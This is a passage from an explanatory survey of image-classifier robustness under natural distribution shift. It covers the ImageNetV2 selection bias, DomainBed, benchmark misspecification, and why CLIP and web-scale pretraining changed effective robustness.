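Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on real images by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 data. The noise in each direction was then proportional to how much the images varied in that direction, so it should affect all classifiers alike. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

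Under ordinary Gaussian noise, a method can therefore help by making a classifier rely less on the vulnerable directions, as the penalty on large weights did in the simulation. But this probably doesn't explain most of the success on ImageNet-C. Miller and colleagues found that the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is generally closer to linear there than on CIFAR-10, yet ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix still scored 14.2 points above the trend.

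### Failures that can be written down

A broader hypothesis is that researchers make progress on a problem when they can specify its failures and sample them during training. Adding fog to a photograph does not change its correct label, so a program can turn any labelled photograph into as many labelled foggy ones as a developer wants. Training on these lowers the average error under fog, which is what the test measures. Developers cannot do the same for ImageNetV2 because they have no program that turns an old ImageNet photograph into a new one.

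The strict form of the hypothesis already fails on ImageNet-C, because AugMix and DeepAugment improve robustness there without sampling the test corruptions. A looser form fits better, in which the training distortions only need to disturb the same image features that the test corruptions disturb.

ImageNet-R is a harder case, because no one can list all the ways to depict a lighthouse in embroidery or plastic. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gains on it to texture. Standard networks rely heavily on the surface texture of objects, which a painting or a toy changes. Varied augmentation often distorts texture, which pushes the network towards other clues. Style transfer, which repaints training photographs in the style of artworks, comes closest to sampling the failures directly. It lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points, but DeepAugment, which doesn't imitate art, lowered it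 by 6.1, which supports the looser form of the hypothesis.

The success on ImageNet-R was also limited. DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the gap between photographs and renditions by about a fifth, from 56.0 to 45.2 points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the renditions.

The looser hypothesis is also easy to fit to results after the fact, since any method that worked can be said to have disturbed the right features. Its predictions for other shifts are more informative. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from pictures of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them in France. French buildings look different in ways that simple distortions do not reproduce, so if the hypothesis is right, augmentation should not help much. A standard ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2 percent in the training countries to 56.7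 percent in France. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4 percent, and the other three augmentation methods they tried raised it.

A test on photographs of clothing fits the hypothesis less well. Other objects hide much of the garment in some of the pictures, which a program can easily imitate by deleting rectangles from the training images. This raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6 on a scale of 100, while style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. Rectangles may imitate an arm or a bag poorly, but being able to describe a failure in words is evidently not enough to fix it.

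Results on tissue slides from different hospitals support the hypothesis better. This is a natural shift with a partly known cause, since hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Models that were 95 percent accurate at the hospitals they had trained on scored from about 50 to 95 percent at a new one. Miller and colleagues then trained models on slides with random colour changes designed to mimic the differences between hospitals. Average accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably, and the $R^2$ between accuracy at the old and new hospitals increased from about 0.40 to 0.77, although large differences between models remained.

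## Whether the problem really resisted effort

The argument from natural shift needs the problem to have stayed largely unsolved despite serious work. But it matters what would have counted as solving it, and "resisted effort" could mean any of three things:

- *No progress.* Accuracy on shifted images did not rise.
- *No extra progress.* Accuracy on shifted images rose only as much as the line predicts from higher in-distribution accuracy.
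- *No return on targeted work.* Methods designed to raise accuracy on shifted images did not raise it.

There has been progress on shifted images, because wherever the linear trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift holds, a model that is more accurate in distribution also does better on the shifted images. Miller and colleagues left open whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the only way, or even the best way, to do better on shifted images.

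Either of the other two claims can be true alone. If a robustness method raises accuracy on old and new images together, the model moves up the line, so there is a return on targeted work but no extra progress. If a model rises above the line for another reason, such as training on far more data, there is extra progress but no return on targeted work. "No extra progress" means that effective robustness $\rho$ is close to zero for every model, and "no return" means that relative robustness $\tau$ is zero or negative for every robustness method.

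According to the adversarial explanation, fixes fail because an opponent responds to them. The argument from natural shift therefore depends mainly on the claim that targeted work did not improve robustness. The direct evidence for this claim is how robustness methods performed on ImageNet's natural shifts and how specialised algorithms performed in DomainBed.

### Progress that users would notice

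One objection is that effective robustness subtracts the progress that users care about. They want a classifier to be right on new images, whatever the reason. From AlexNet to the best model of 2019, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 28 points, yet effective robustness hardly changed, because accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted nearly all of the gain.

If the line continued far enough, ordinary progress might even solve the problem. The table extends the rough line through those two models, but no model of the time was accurate enough to test the last row.

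| Accuracy on the original images | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Gap | Errors on new images per error on old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 81.6% | 8.4 points | 1.8 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 2.0 points | 3.0 |

The gap in percentage points nearly closes, but the error rate of the model at the bottom is three times as high on new images as on the ordinary test. This hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but it might matter to a hospital that approved a classifier because of its 1 percent error rate.

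The objection is right about users and is a good reason not to say that robustness "stagnated", but it doesn't show that targeted work helped. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared algorithms by their raw accuracy on unseen domains, and the specialised algorithms still did little or no better than standard training.

### The selection artefact in ImageNetV2

Another objection is that much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 came from a statistical mistake. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the mistake to the step where Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked an image as showing the object.

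With only about ten workers per image, this share is a noisy estimate. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, while the new candidates came straight from a Flickr search, so most of them were poorer examples of their class. If an ImageNet image and a Flickr candidate both had a share of 70 percent, the candidate was more likely to have reached that figure by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These look like the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time when flipped again. Rechecking the original flips would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, the average selection frequencies of 0.73 and 0.71 seemed to confirm a good match because the team had calculated them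 from the same readings it used to choose the images.

A simplified model shows how the error depends on the number of workers $n$. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ among the candidates. The matched set then has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}\;+\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{candidates}}$$

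With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29 percent of the matched set would look like unfiltered candidates. With forty workers, 9 percent would.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed every ImageNetV2 image and a sample of the original images to 40 workers each. Selection frequency averaged 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. The bias also shows up in the first team's own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

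Engstrom and colleagues next estimated how models would have scored if the match had been exact. Reweighting the images by the new readings cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Accounting for the noise left in those readings reduced it further, to 4.6 points with a standard correction and to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5, with a fitted model of the noise. They suspect that the true figure is lower still, because they did not account for some workers ticking images more readily than others.

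This correction seriously weakens the claim that models lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on a nearly perfect copy of a test set, but it has much less effect on the claim that robustness methods failed. The corrected accuracies still fall on a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 instead of 1.13, and the correction does not move models with a robustness method above that line.

The artefact also doesn't explain why models did worse than people. Shankar and colleagues tested both on these same images, including those that got in by luck, and only the models lost much accuracy. Images that fewer workers recognise at a glance are evidently much harder for models than for careful human labellers. Engstrom and colleagues suggest studying this sensitivity as a distribution shift of its own.

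Other shifted test sets may also be hard partly because they contain a larger share of difficult images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score, which reflects how strongly its features suggest wrong classes. For example, the sea behind a ship may also be typical of one other class. Shifted test sets had higher average scores than the original ones, and error rates rose with the score. The larger share of confusing images therefore accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

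An example with invented numbers shows how this alone could produce something like the line. Suppose 20 percent of the old images and 40 percent of the new ones are hard. A model that gets 90 percent of easy images and 40 percent of hard ones right scores 80 percent on the old set and 70 percent on the new. A better model, with 95 and 60 percent, scores 88 and 81. Whatever helps with hard images raises both scores, while a method that prepares a model for noise or fog doesn't address any specific difference between the two sets.

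### Shifts without a line

The line is also absent for some shifts. One example is Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides on which equally accurate models scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent at a new hospital. A model has to decide whether a small patch of tissue from a breast cancer patient contains tumour. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that a model may have learned to rely on traces of how the first three hospitals stained or collected their samples, which don't help it detect tumour elsewhere.

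The spread remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random variation between runs does not explain it. Pretraining the models on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable either.

The claim of no extra progress is false for Camelyon17, where some models did far better on slides from a new hospital than others with equal in-distribution accuracy. This is of limited use to a developer, who cannot tell which models will do better without labelled slides from that hospital.

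In a 2023 conference paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues found that higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the Camelyon17 data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions that were slightly more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern became clearer when the team trained 24 classifiers at a time and pushed them to rely on different features.

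The team found inverse relationships on four of five further datasets. In one of these, a model sorts research abstracts by subject, and the test abstracts come from a different period than the training abstracts. Another is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers reversed the link between birds and backgrounds between training and test.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such cases because they looked at too narrow a selection of models. When they plotted only the Camelyon17 models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the downward trends merged into a vertical band similar to one an earlier study had reported. They also warn that researchers who choose models by in-distribution accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, will miss the best ones whenever the relationship is inverse.

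The warning applies to DomainBed, where one of the rules for choosing settings uses held-out images from the training domains. This rule might have made a good robustness method look useless by discarding its best models. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing settings with images from the test domain, which avoids the problem, and CORAL then beat standard training by only half a point. Poor selection can't be the main reason the specialised algorithms helped so little.

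### Wrong labels and misleading clues

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of conditions that reverses the trend. In their first experiment, a network decides whether a handwritten digit is less than 5. The researchers gave each digit a colour that tended to go with its label, and flipped some of the labels at random. They trained the network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested it on new digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label.

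Networks that did better on the original source also did better on the new digits when few labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were. A likely reason is that a digit's shape cannot explain a wrong label, so a network that has to reproduce that label must memorise incidental details of the image, which change with the shift.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $m$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift pushes these features against the weights by $\gamma$ on average, with random variation $\sigma$. Let $C$ be the highest score that the classifier gives any image before the shift, and suppose $C\le\tau\gamma m$. Then the chance that the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one is at least

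$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $C=10$, at least 39 percent of these answers change when there are 100 irrelevant features, and at least 99.8 percent change when there are 400. More data does not necessarily help, because at a constant rate of mislabelling a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the researchers' simulations, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

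Their second experiment used satellite images of 30 kinds of object. They selected the training images so that the kind of object was linked to the region of the world, applied 50 percent label noise, and tested the models on the ordinary WILDS test set. Across more than 400 models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related if the models had memorised all the noisy labels. Without label noise the relationship was positive, even though the misleading link to regions remained. It was also positive, though weaker, when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the models from memorising all the noisy labels.

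So the reversal requires misleading clues, wrong labels and complete memorisation together. A noise rate of 50 percent is extreme and early stopping is a simple remedy, so this probably explains few failures in practice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several specialised algorithms can, in theory, keep learning the right features despite wrong labels, but experiments on artificial and real datasets with added label noise gave no clear evidence that this makes them better in general.

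These exceptions show that not every natural shift resisted effort, so they cannot all be treated as one problem. On Camelyon17, for example, random colour changes during training raised average accuracy at the new hospital. But the argument from natural shift needs only one non-adversarial problem that resisted effort, and shifts like the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could still qualify.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a good method

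A more fundamental objection is that the benchmarks on which the line does hold may be poor tests of many robustness methods. Many of these methods aim to stop models from relying on spurious features, such as the pasture behind a cow, which predict the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. If relying on these features doesn't lower accuracy on the shifted test set, a method that prevents it cannot show any benefit there.

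Suppose a classifier has to choose between two classes. The shape of the object gives the right answer for 75 percent of images everywhere. Its colour gives the right answer for 90 percent of the training images and for a share $q$ of the shifted ones. Now consider models that go by colour on some proportion of images and by shape on the rest. Their two accuracies lie on a line:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{D'}=0.75+\frac{q-0.75}{0.15}\,(\mathrm{acc}_D-0.75)$$

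If $q$ is 80 percent, the line slopes upwards. A model that uses only colour falls from 90 to 80 percent accuracy but still beats a model that uses only shape. A method that taught the model to ignore colour would lower its accuracy on both test sets and look like a failure. If $q$ is 60 percent, the line slopes downwards, and the same method raises accuracy on the shifted images from 60 to 75 percent. In this example, the method's benefit shows up on the benchmark only if the usual upward trend disappears.

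In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted test. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which correlations hold.

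Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a failure that a misspecified benchmark would miss. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs in images, but many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that relies on the tube may miss patients who still need one. It would still pass a test at a new hospital if the test images also came mostly from treated patients.

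The choice of test domains can have the same effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes coloured digits in three domains. Colour agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in the first domain and 80 percent in the second, but usually points to the wrong label in the third. Standard methods did well when tested on either of the first two domains and badly on the third. Adding another domain where colour mostly agreed with the label did not fix this weakness. When the added domain was instead one where colour usually pointed to the wrong label, the worst result came much closer to the typical one, because models tested on one such domain could learn from the other that colour was unreliable.

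Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on a shifted benchmark overall, the benchmark may contain images on which this trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a program that searches a shifted test set for such images. It found subsets of them in widely used benchmarks, and some subsets contained more than half of the test images. The images in a subset had recognisable content in common, which makes it less likely that the reversals were coincidences. However, the program chose images by how models performed on them, which is closer to selection by an adversary than to ordinary sampling of new photographs.

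This objection considerably weakens the evidence from DomainBed. Some of the algorithms that failed to beat standard training may have worked as their designers intended, but on tests where that could not help. Dong and colleagues report a related finding from work on the NICO++ benchmark, that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

But a misspecified benchmark can still measure a real problem. In the invented example with $q$ at 80 percent, the colour model loses ten points, which would matter to a user. Models also lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, while human accuracy did not fall. If spurious features did not cause this loss, the researchers' methods failed because they targeted the wrong cause. That would still be a failure of targeted work without an adversary.

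Researchers have also tried to make tests harder in the way the objection asks. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* compares eight specialised methods on medical images and on patients' measurements over time. The researchers deliberately introduced misleading correlations and biased samples. On real medical images, the methods brought no significant gain over standard training. On the measurements over time, they brought gains under some of the introduced shifts. This gives the objection some support, but the gains were small even on tests designed to be harder, and it isn't clear whether these tests meet the conditions of Salaudeen and colleagues.

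### How much effort there was

Natural shift may have resisted effort only because researchers put less effort into it than into adversarial examples, or started later. The available paper counts suggest less effort, though they do not measure the same thing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from ten years of domain generalisation. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each of the three main machine learning conferences had just received 50 to 100 papers on defences against adversarial examples. One round of conferences may therefore have received more papers on defences than the review covered from a whole decade.

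A review does not cover every paper, however, and domain generalisation is only part of the work on natural shift. Carlini's estimate is for submissions, and conferences will have rejected some of these and received others twice. Counting papers on robustness also leaves out ordinary work on accuracy, which helped the most.

The timing matters most for ImageNet, because designers had little time to develop methods for ImageNetV2 between its release in 2019 and 2020, when Taori and colleagues published their comparison of 204 models. The comparison therefore cannot show that years of work on new photographs had failed.

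By 2020, domain generalisation researchers had worked on unseen domains for a decade. If they had only needed more time, their algorithms should at least have shown steady gains by then. Many papers did report gains, but these mostly disappeared in DomainBed's common testbed. More recent work has been somewhat more successful, with gains of up to 8 points on video, sound and motor data in 2026, so further effort may be starting to help with some kinds of data.

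The two main bodies of evidence have different weaknesses. Researchers worked on domain generalisation for longer and targeted it more directly, but many of its benchmarks may have been unable to show that a method was good. The comparison with people on ImageNetV2 shows that models had room to improve, but hardly anyone had time to design a method for it by 2020.

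## What broad pretraining changed

By 2020, extra training data had lifted some models above the line, though usually not far. The table shows Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 results for four networks trained on extra data.

| Extra training data | Network | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's wider database, 11,000 classes | ResNet-152 | +2.1 points |
| 1 billion Instagram images | ResNeXt | +1.5 points |
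| 300 million images collected by Google | EfficientNet-L2 | +1.1 points |
| The same 300 million images | ResNet-101 | −0.23 points |

The amount of data doesn't explain these results. Two of the networks learned from the same 300 million images, yet one ended above the line and the other below it. The largest gain came from ImageNet's wider database, the smallest of the three collections at about 14 million images. Shrinking the standard ImageNet training set had also left effective robustness unchanged.

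Taori and colleagues suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might matter. Another possibility was that extra data helps only once a model has almost nothing left to learn from the original source. On ImageNet-R the gains reached 29.1 points but were uneven there too. The team thought further progress would probably require new algorithms and a better understanding of training data.

### Learning from captions

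The next large gain came in 2021 from CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, instead of from class labels.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the other turns a text $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length. During training, the model receives a large batch of images and texts and has to work out which text belongs to which image. For each image there are 32,768 candidate texts, according to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model. The model compares an image with a text by the cosine of the angle between their lists. For image $i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, training tries to minimise

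$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i),\,g(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\cos(f(x_i),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect it. For example, if three texts have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is correct, and $\tau$ is 0.05, that probability is 87 percent. A second term does the same for each text, comparing it with all the images.

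To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples from the task. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) shows that this classifier is an ordinary linear classifier on top of the image network, with weights that come from the class descriptions instead of labelled photographs.

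OpenAI reported that CLIP matched ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images, and that it closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted test sets. The improvement was smaller on ImageNetV2. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP lost 6 percentage points of accuracy there, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

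The gains were largest when the style of the images changed. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. Versions trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with text, scored almost 40 points above the line on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 7 points on ObjectNet and 5 on ImageNetV2.

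These figures measure effective robustness, which does not guarantee higher accuracy. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models were more accurate than the corresponding ImageNet models on six of seven natural shifts. The exception was ImageNetV2, where the CLIP models showed effective robustness but were no more accurate. A developer who expected only new photographs similar to ImageNet's would have gained little accuracy by switching to zero-shot CLIP.

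OpenAI's explanation for the gap is that ordinary models "cheat" by training for the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam questions. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP's image network. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 percentage points but did not improve average accuracy on seven shifted test sets. So part of what a model learns from ImageNet's labels helps only on ImageNet. But this doesn't explain why CLIP was so good on the shifted sets before the researchers fitted the classifier.

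### Isolating the cause

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in at least five ways that might have made it robust. It was trained on more images, from a different source, with text and a different objective, and it used text again to describe the classes. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

To test the effect of text, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet had been released without captions, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered these for 463,622 of the training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94 percent of these images.

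Fang and colleagues then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's training method, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The network trained on captions was less accurate on ImageNet (31.5 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for the one trained on labels), but both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP's. In a further test, they started from CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

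The opposite experiment kept a web collection's images and removed almost all the text. The collection, YFCC-15M, contains nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images, and CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues started with a network that had learned from these images alone, by recognising altered versions of the same picture. They then trained it further as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label.

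| Training on YFCC-15M | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so learning from language was not necessary for it.

The wording of the class descriptions did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred trials, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, just as mixing in random guesses would. Three other training objectives similar to CLIP's brought little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. To rule out the number of images as the cause, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments, in which models trained on random subsets stayed on the same line.

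The remaining explanation is the source of the images, and the switch from ImageNet to YFCC-15M is direct evidence for it. Both collections draw on Flickr, so the difference cannot come from the website. It more likely comes from how people chose the images, since ImageNet's makers kept only photographs that workers recognised as showing the class. Fang and colleagues think text helps indirectly, because it lets developers train on varied web images without labelling them consistently.

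The case against dataset size is somewhat weaker in practice than in the experiments. A random subset of ImageNet contains the same kinds of image as the whole, but a larger web crawl probably includes kinds that a smaller one misses, so a developer may need more data to get more variety.

Crabbé and colleagues looked for traces of the different training data inside the networks. In many robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers that represent an image are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when some values are extreme. Kurtosis stayed near 3 in networks trained only on ImageNet's images, whether they had learned from labels or captions. The extreme values also disappeared when the robust models were trained further on ImageNet, but the models kept some of their robustness. A network can therefore be robust without the extreme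 values, which may be only a side effect.

### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that combining several data collections usually does not make models more robust, although the added variety might be expected to help. They trained CLIP models on six public sources, each with 5 to 15 million images, taken from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two wider collections of web pages.

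No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced practically the same line.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 15 million images, half from Flickr (YFCC-15M) and half from LAION. These models fell on a line between the Flickr and LAION lines. Using all 30 million images gave the same line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between the two. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, had the same effect as mixing the training data.

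They explain this with a simplified model similar to the Gaussian one of Miller and colleagues. Let $u$ be the direction of the class averages in the training source, $v$ their direction in the original test set and $v'$ their direction in the shifted one. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the length of the class average divided by the noise in each test set. On the probit scale, models trained on the source then lie close to a line through the origin with slope

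$$\frac{r'\cos(v',u)}{r\cos(v,u)}$$

The slope depends on the training source but not on the number of images or the training method. Mixing two sources averages their class means, so apart from constant factors it also averages the numerators and denominators of their slopes. The new slope therefore lies between the two old ones.

For example, suppose $r=r'$ and the class averages in the shifted test set lie at 60 degrees to those in the original. Source A's class averages point in the same direction as the original test set's, and source B's lie halfway between those of the two test sets. The table compares models that all have 90 percent accuracy on the original images.

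| Training source | Slope | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 73.9% |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.73 | 82.6% |
| B | 1.00 | 90.0% |

Adding data from A to a collection made up of B makes the model less robust, even though the collection is now larger and more varied. Fang and colleagues described the cause of CLIP's robustness as a more diverse training distribution, but diversity alone seems to be the wrong description. In this simplified model, what matters is how well the training images match the shifted ones relative to the original ones. (Whether the match on real test sets is so close that the images are hardly unfamiliar is a separate question.)

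Nguyen and colleagues also used the model to study filtering. LAION's makers had used CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. In the simplified model, filtering a collection with a more robust model raises the slope, but not above the filtering model's own slope. If this also holds for real images, some of the robustness of LAION-trained models may come from CLIP.

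These experiments used far fewer images than the 400 million used to train the original CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues expect the results to carry over because small and large CLIP models followed the same trends in earlier work.

### Which accuracy counts as in-distribution

All the effective robustness figures so far treat ImageNet accuracy as in-distribution accuracy, which it isn't for a model trained on Flickr or LAION. Shi and colleagues showed that changing the reference test can reverse the result.

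Researchers built a second test set from held-out YFCC-15M images, which they labeled by matching captions to class names. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, models trained on YFCC-15M lay mostly above those trained on ImageNet, but the order mostly reversed when they plotted it against accuracy on the YFCC-15M test set. A model tends to look robust when the reference test comes from other models' training data, because it does relatively badly on that test.

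Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy on the shifted images from both reference tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the new baseline is

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

The logit rescales accuracies much as the probit does, and expit is its inverse. The baseline is now a plane rather than a line, and it is fitted to models trained on ImageNet, on the web collection, or on a mixture of both.

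The table gives effective robustness in percentage points for two groups of models trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues trained the first group on up to 15 million images and used it to fit the baselines. The second group is the OpenCLIP models, which they did not use in the fit.

| Shifted test set | Small models, ImageNet only | Small models, both references | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, both references |
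|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.3 |

For models trained on YFCC-15M, the average fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers after accounting for each model's training data. On this view, web-trained models lose as much accuracy as other models on images unlike their training data, but their training data covers more kinds of images.

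The near-zero averages are less decisive than they look, because accuracy on LAION images predicts well whether a model trained on LAION. A plane that includes this accuracy can therefore absorb a constant difference between the two groups of models, whatever caused it. The close fit shows that accuracy on LAION images and on sketches rise together, but not that one accounts for the other. The OpenCLIP models also stayed 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R.

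Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It requires knowing the training data, so it cannot assess OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose training images are private. It also assumes that the two reference tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets.

Changing the baseline doesn't change any model's accuracy, so a developer who needs to classify sketches still has good reason to prefer the LAION model. The ImageNet line is also the baseline that robustness methods had failed to beat. Crabbé and colleagues keep ImageNet as the reference for their study and regard CLIP's advantage there as beyond doubt.

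### What fine-tuning takes away

Developers often fine-tune a zero-shot model, training it further on labelled examples to raise its accuracy on their own task. In earlier experiments that Fang and colleagues cite, effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models often returned to the line after fine-tuning, as on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images in FMoW, but not on the wildlife photographs in iWildCam.

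CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet seem to keep part of their robustness advantage. Crabbé and colleagues tested five network designs and six pretraining collections. Fine-tuning made the models less robust, but the remaining robustness was significant for almost every collection. Models trained only on ImageNet typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the shifted test sets.

The results of Shi and colleagues appear to disagree because of how they fitted the line. They fitted it to LAION and ImageNet models together, and their fine-tuned LAION models averaged 1.3 points below it when ImageNet was the only reference. Models trained only on ImageNet averaged 5.1 points below it, so the fine-tuned models were still almost 4 points better. For models that began with YFCC-15M, the same comparison leaves an advantage of only about half a point.

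Some of the loss is avoidable. WiSE-FT combines a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and aims to keep the original model's robustness and the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With it, the LAION models did better than ordinary fine-tuned models on all four shifted sets and averaged 8.3 points above the same line. Even with both reference tests, 4.7 points of that margin remained.

WiSE-FT was designed for robustness, so targeted work did help here, but only for models that broad data had already made robust. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the remaining gain, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model made by combining two others.

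### Photographs of photographs

Newer models still fail on some images when only how they are captured changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 classifiers on new photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. The models included ordinary classifiers, image-text models and networks that learn from images without labels, such as Meta's DINOv3.

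The pictures on screens were photographed under 54 combinations of conditions and the prints under 162. Wei and colleagues grouped these conditions by the average accuracy of the 44 models. Average accuracy was at least 40 percent in the mild group and below 20 percent in the extreme group, which included some of the prints.

This is a borderline case of natural shift, because the researchers started from existing images, but a camera made the changes instead of a program. The averages combine strong and weak models, so the best ones may do much better. It is also unclear how much of the loss is due to the models, because people have not yet checked whether the objects in the new photographs are still recognisable.

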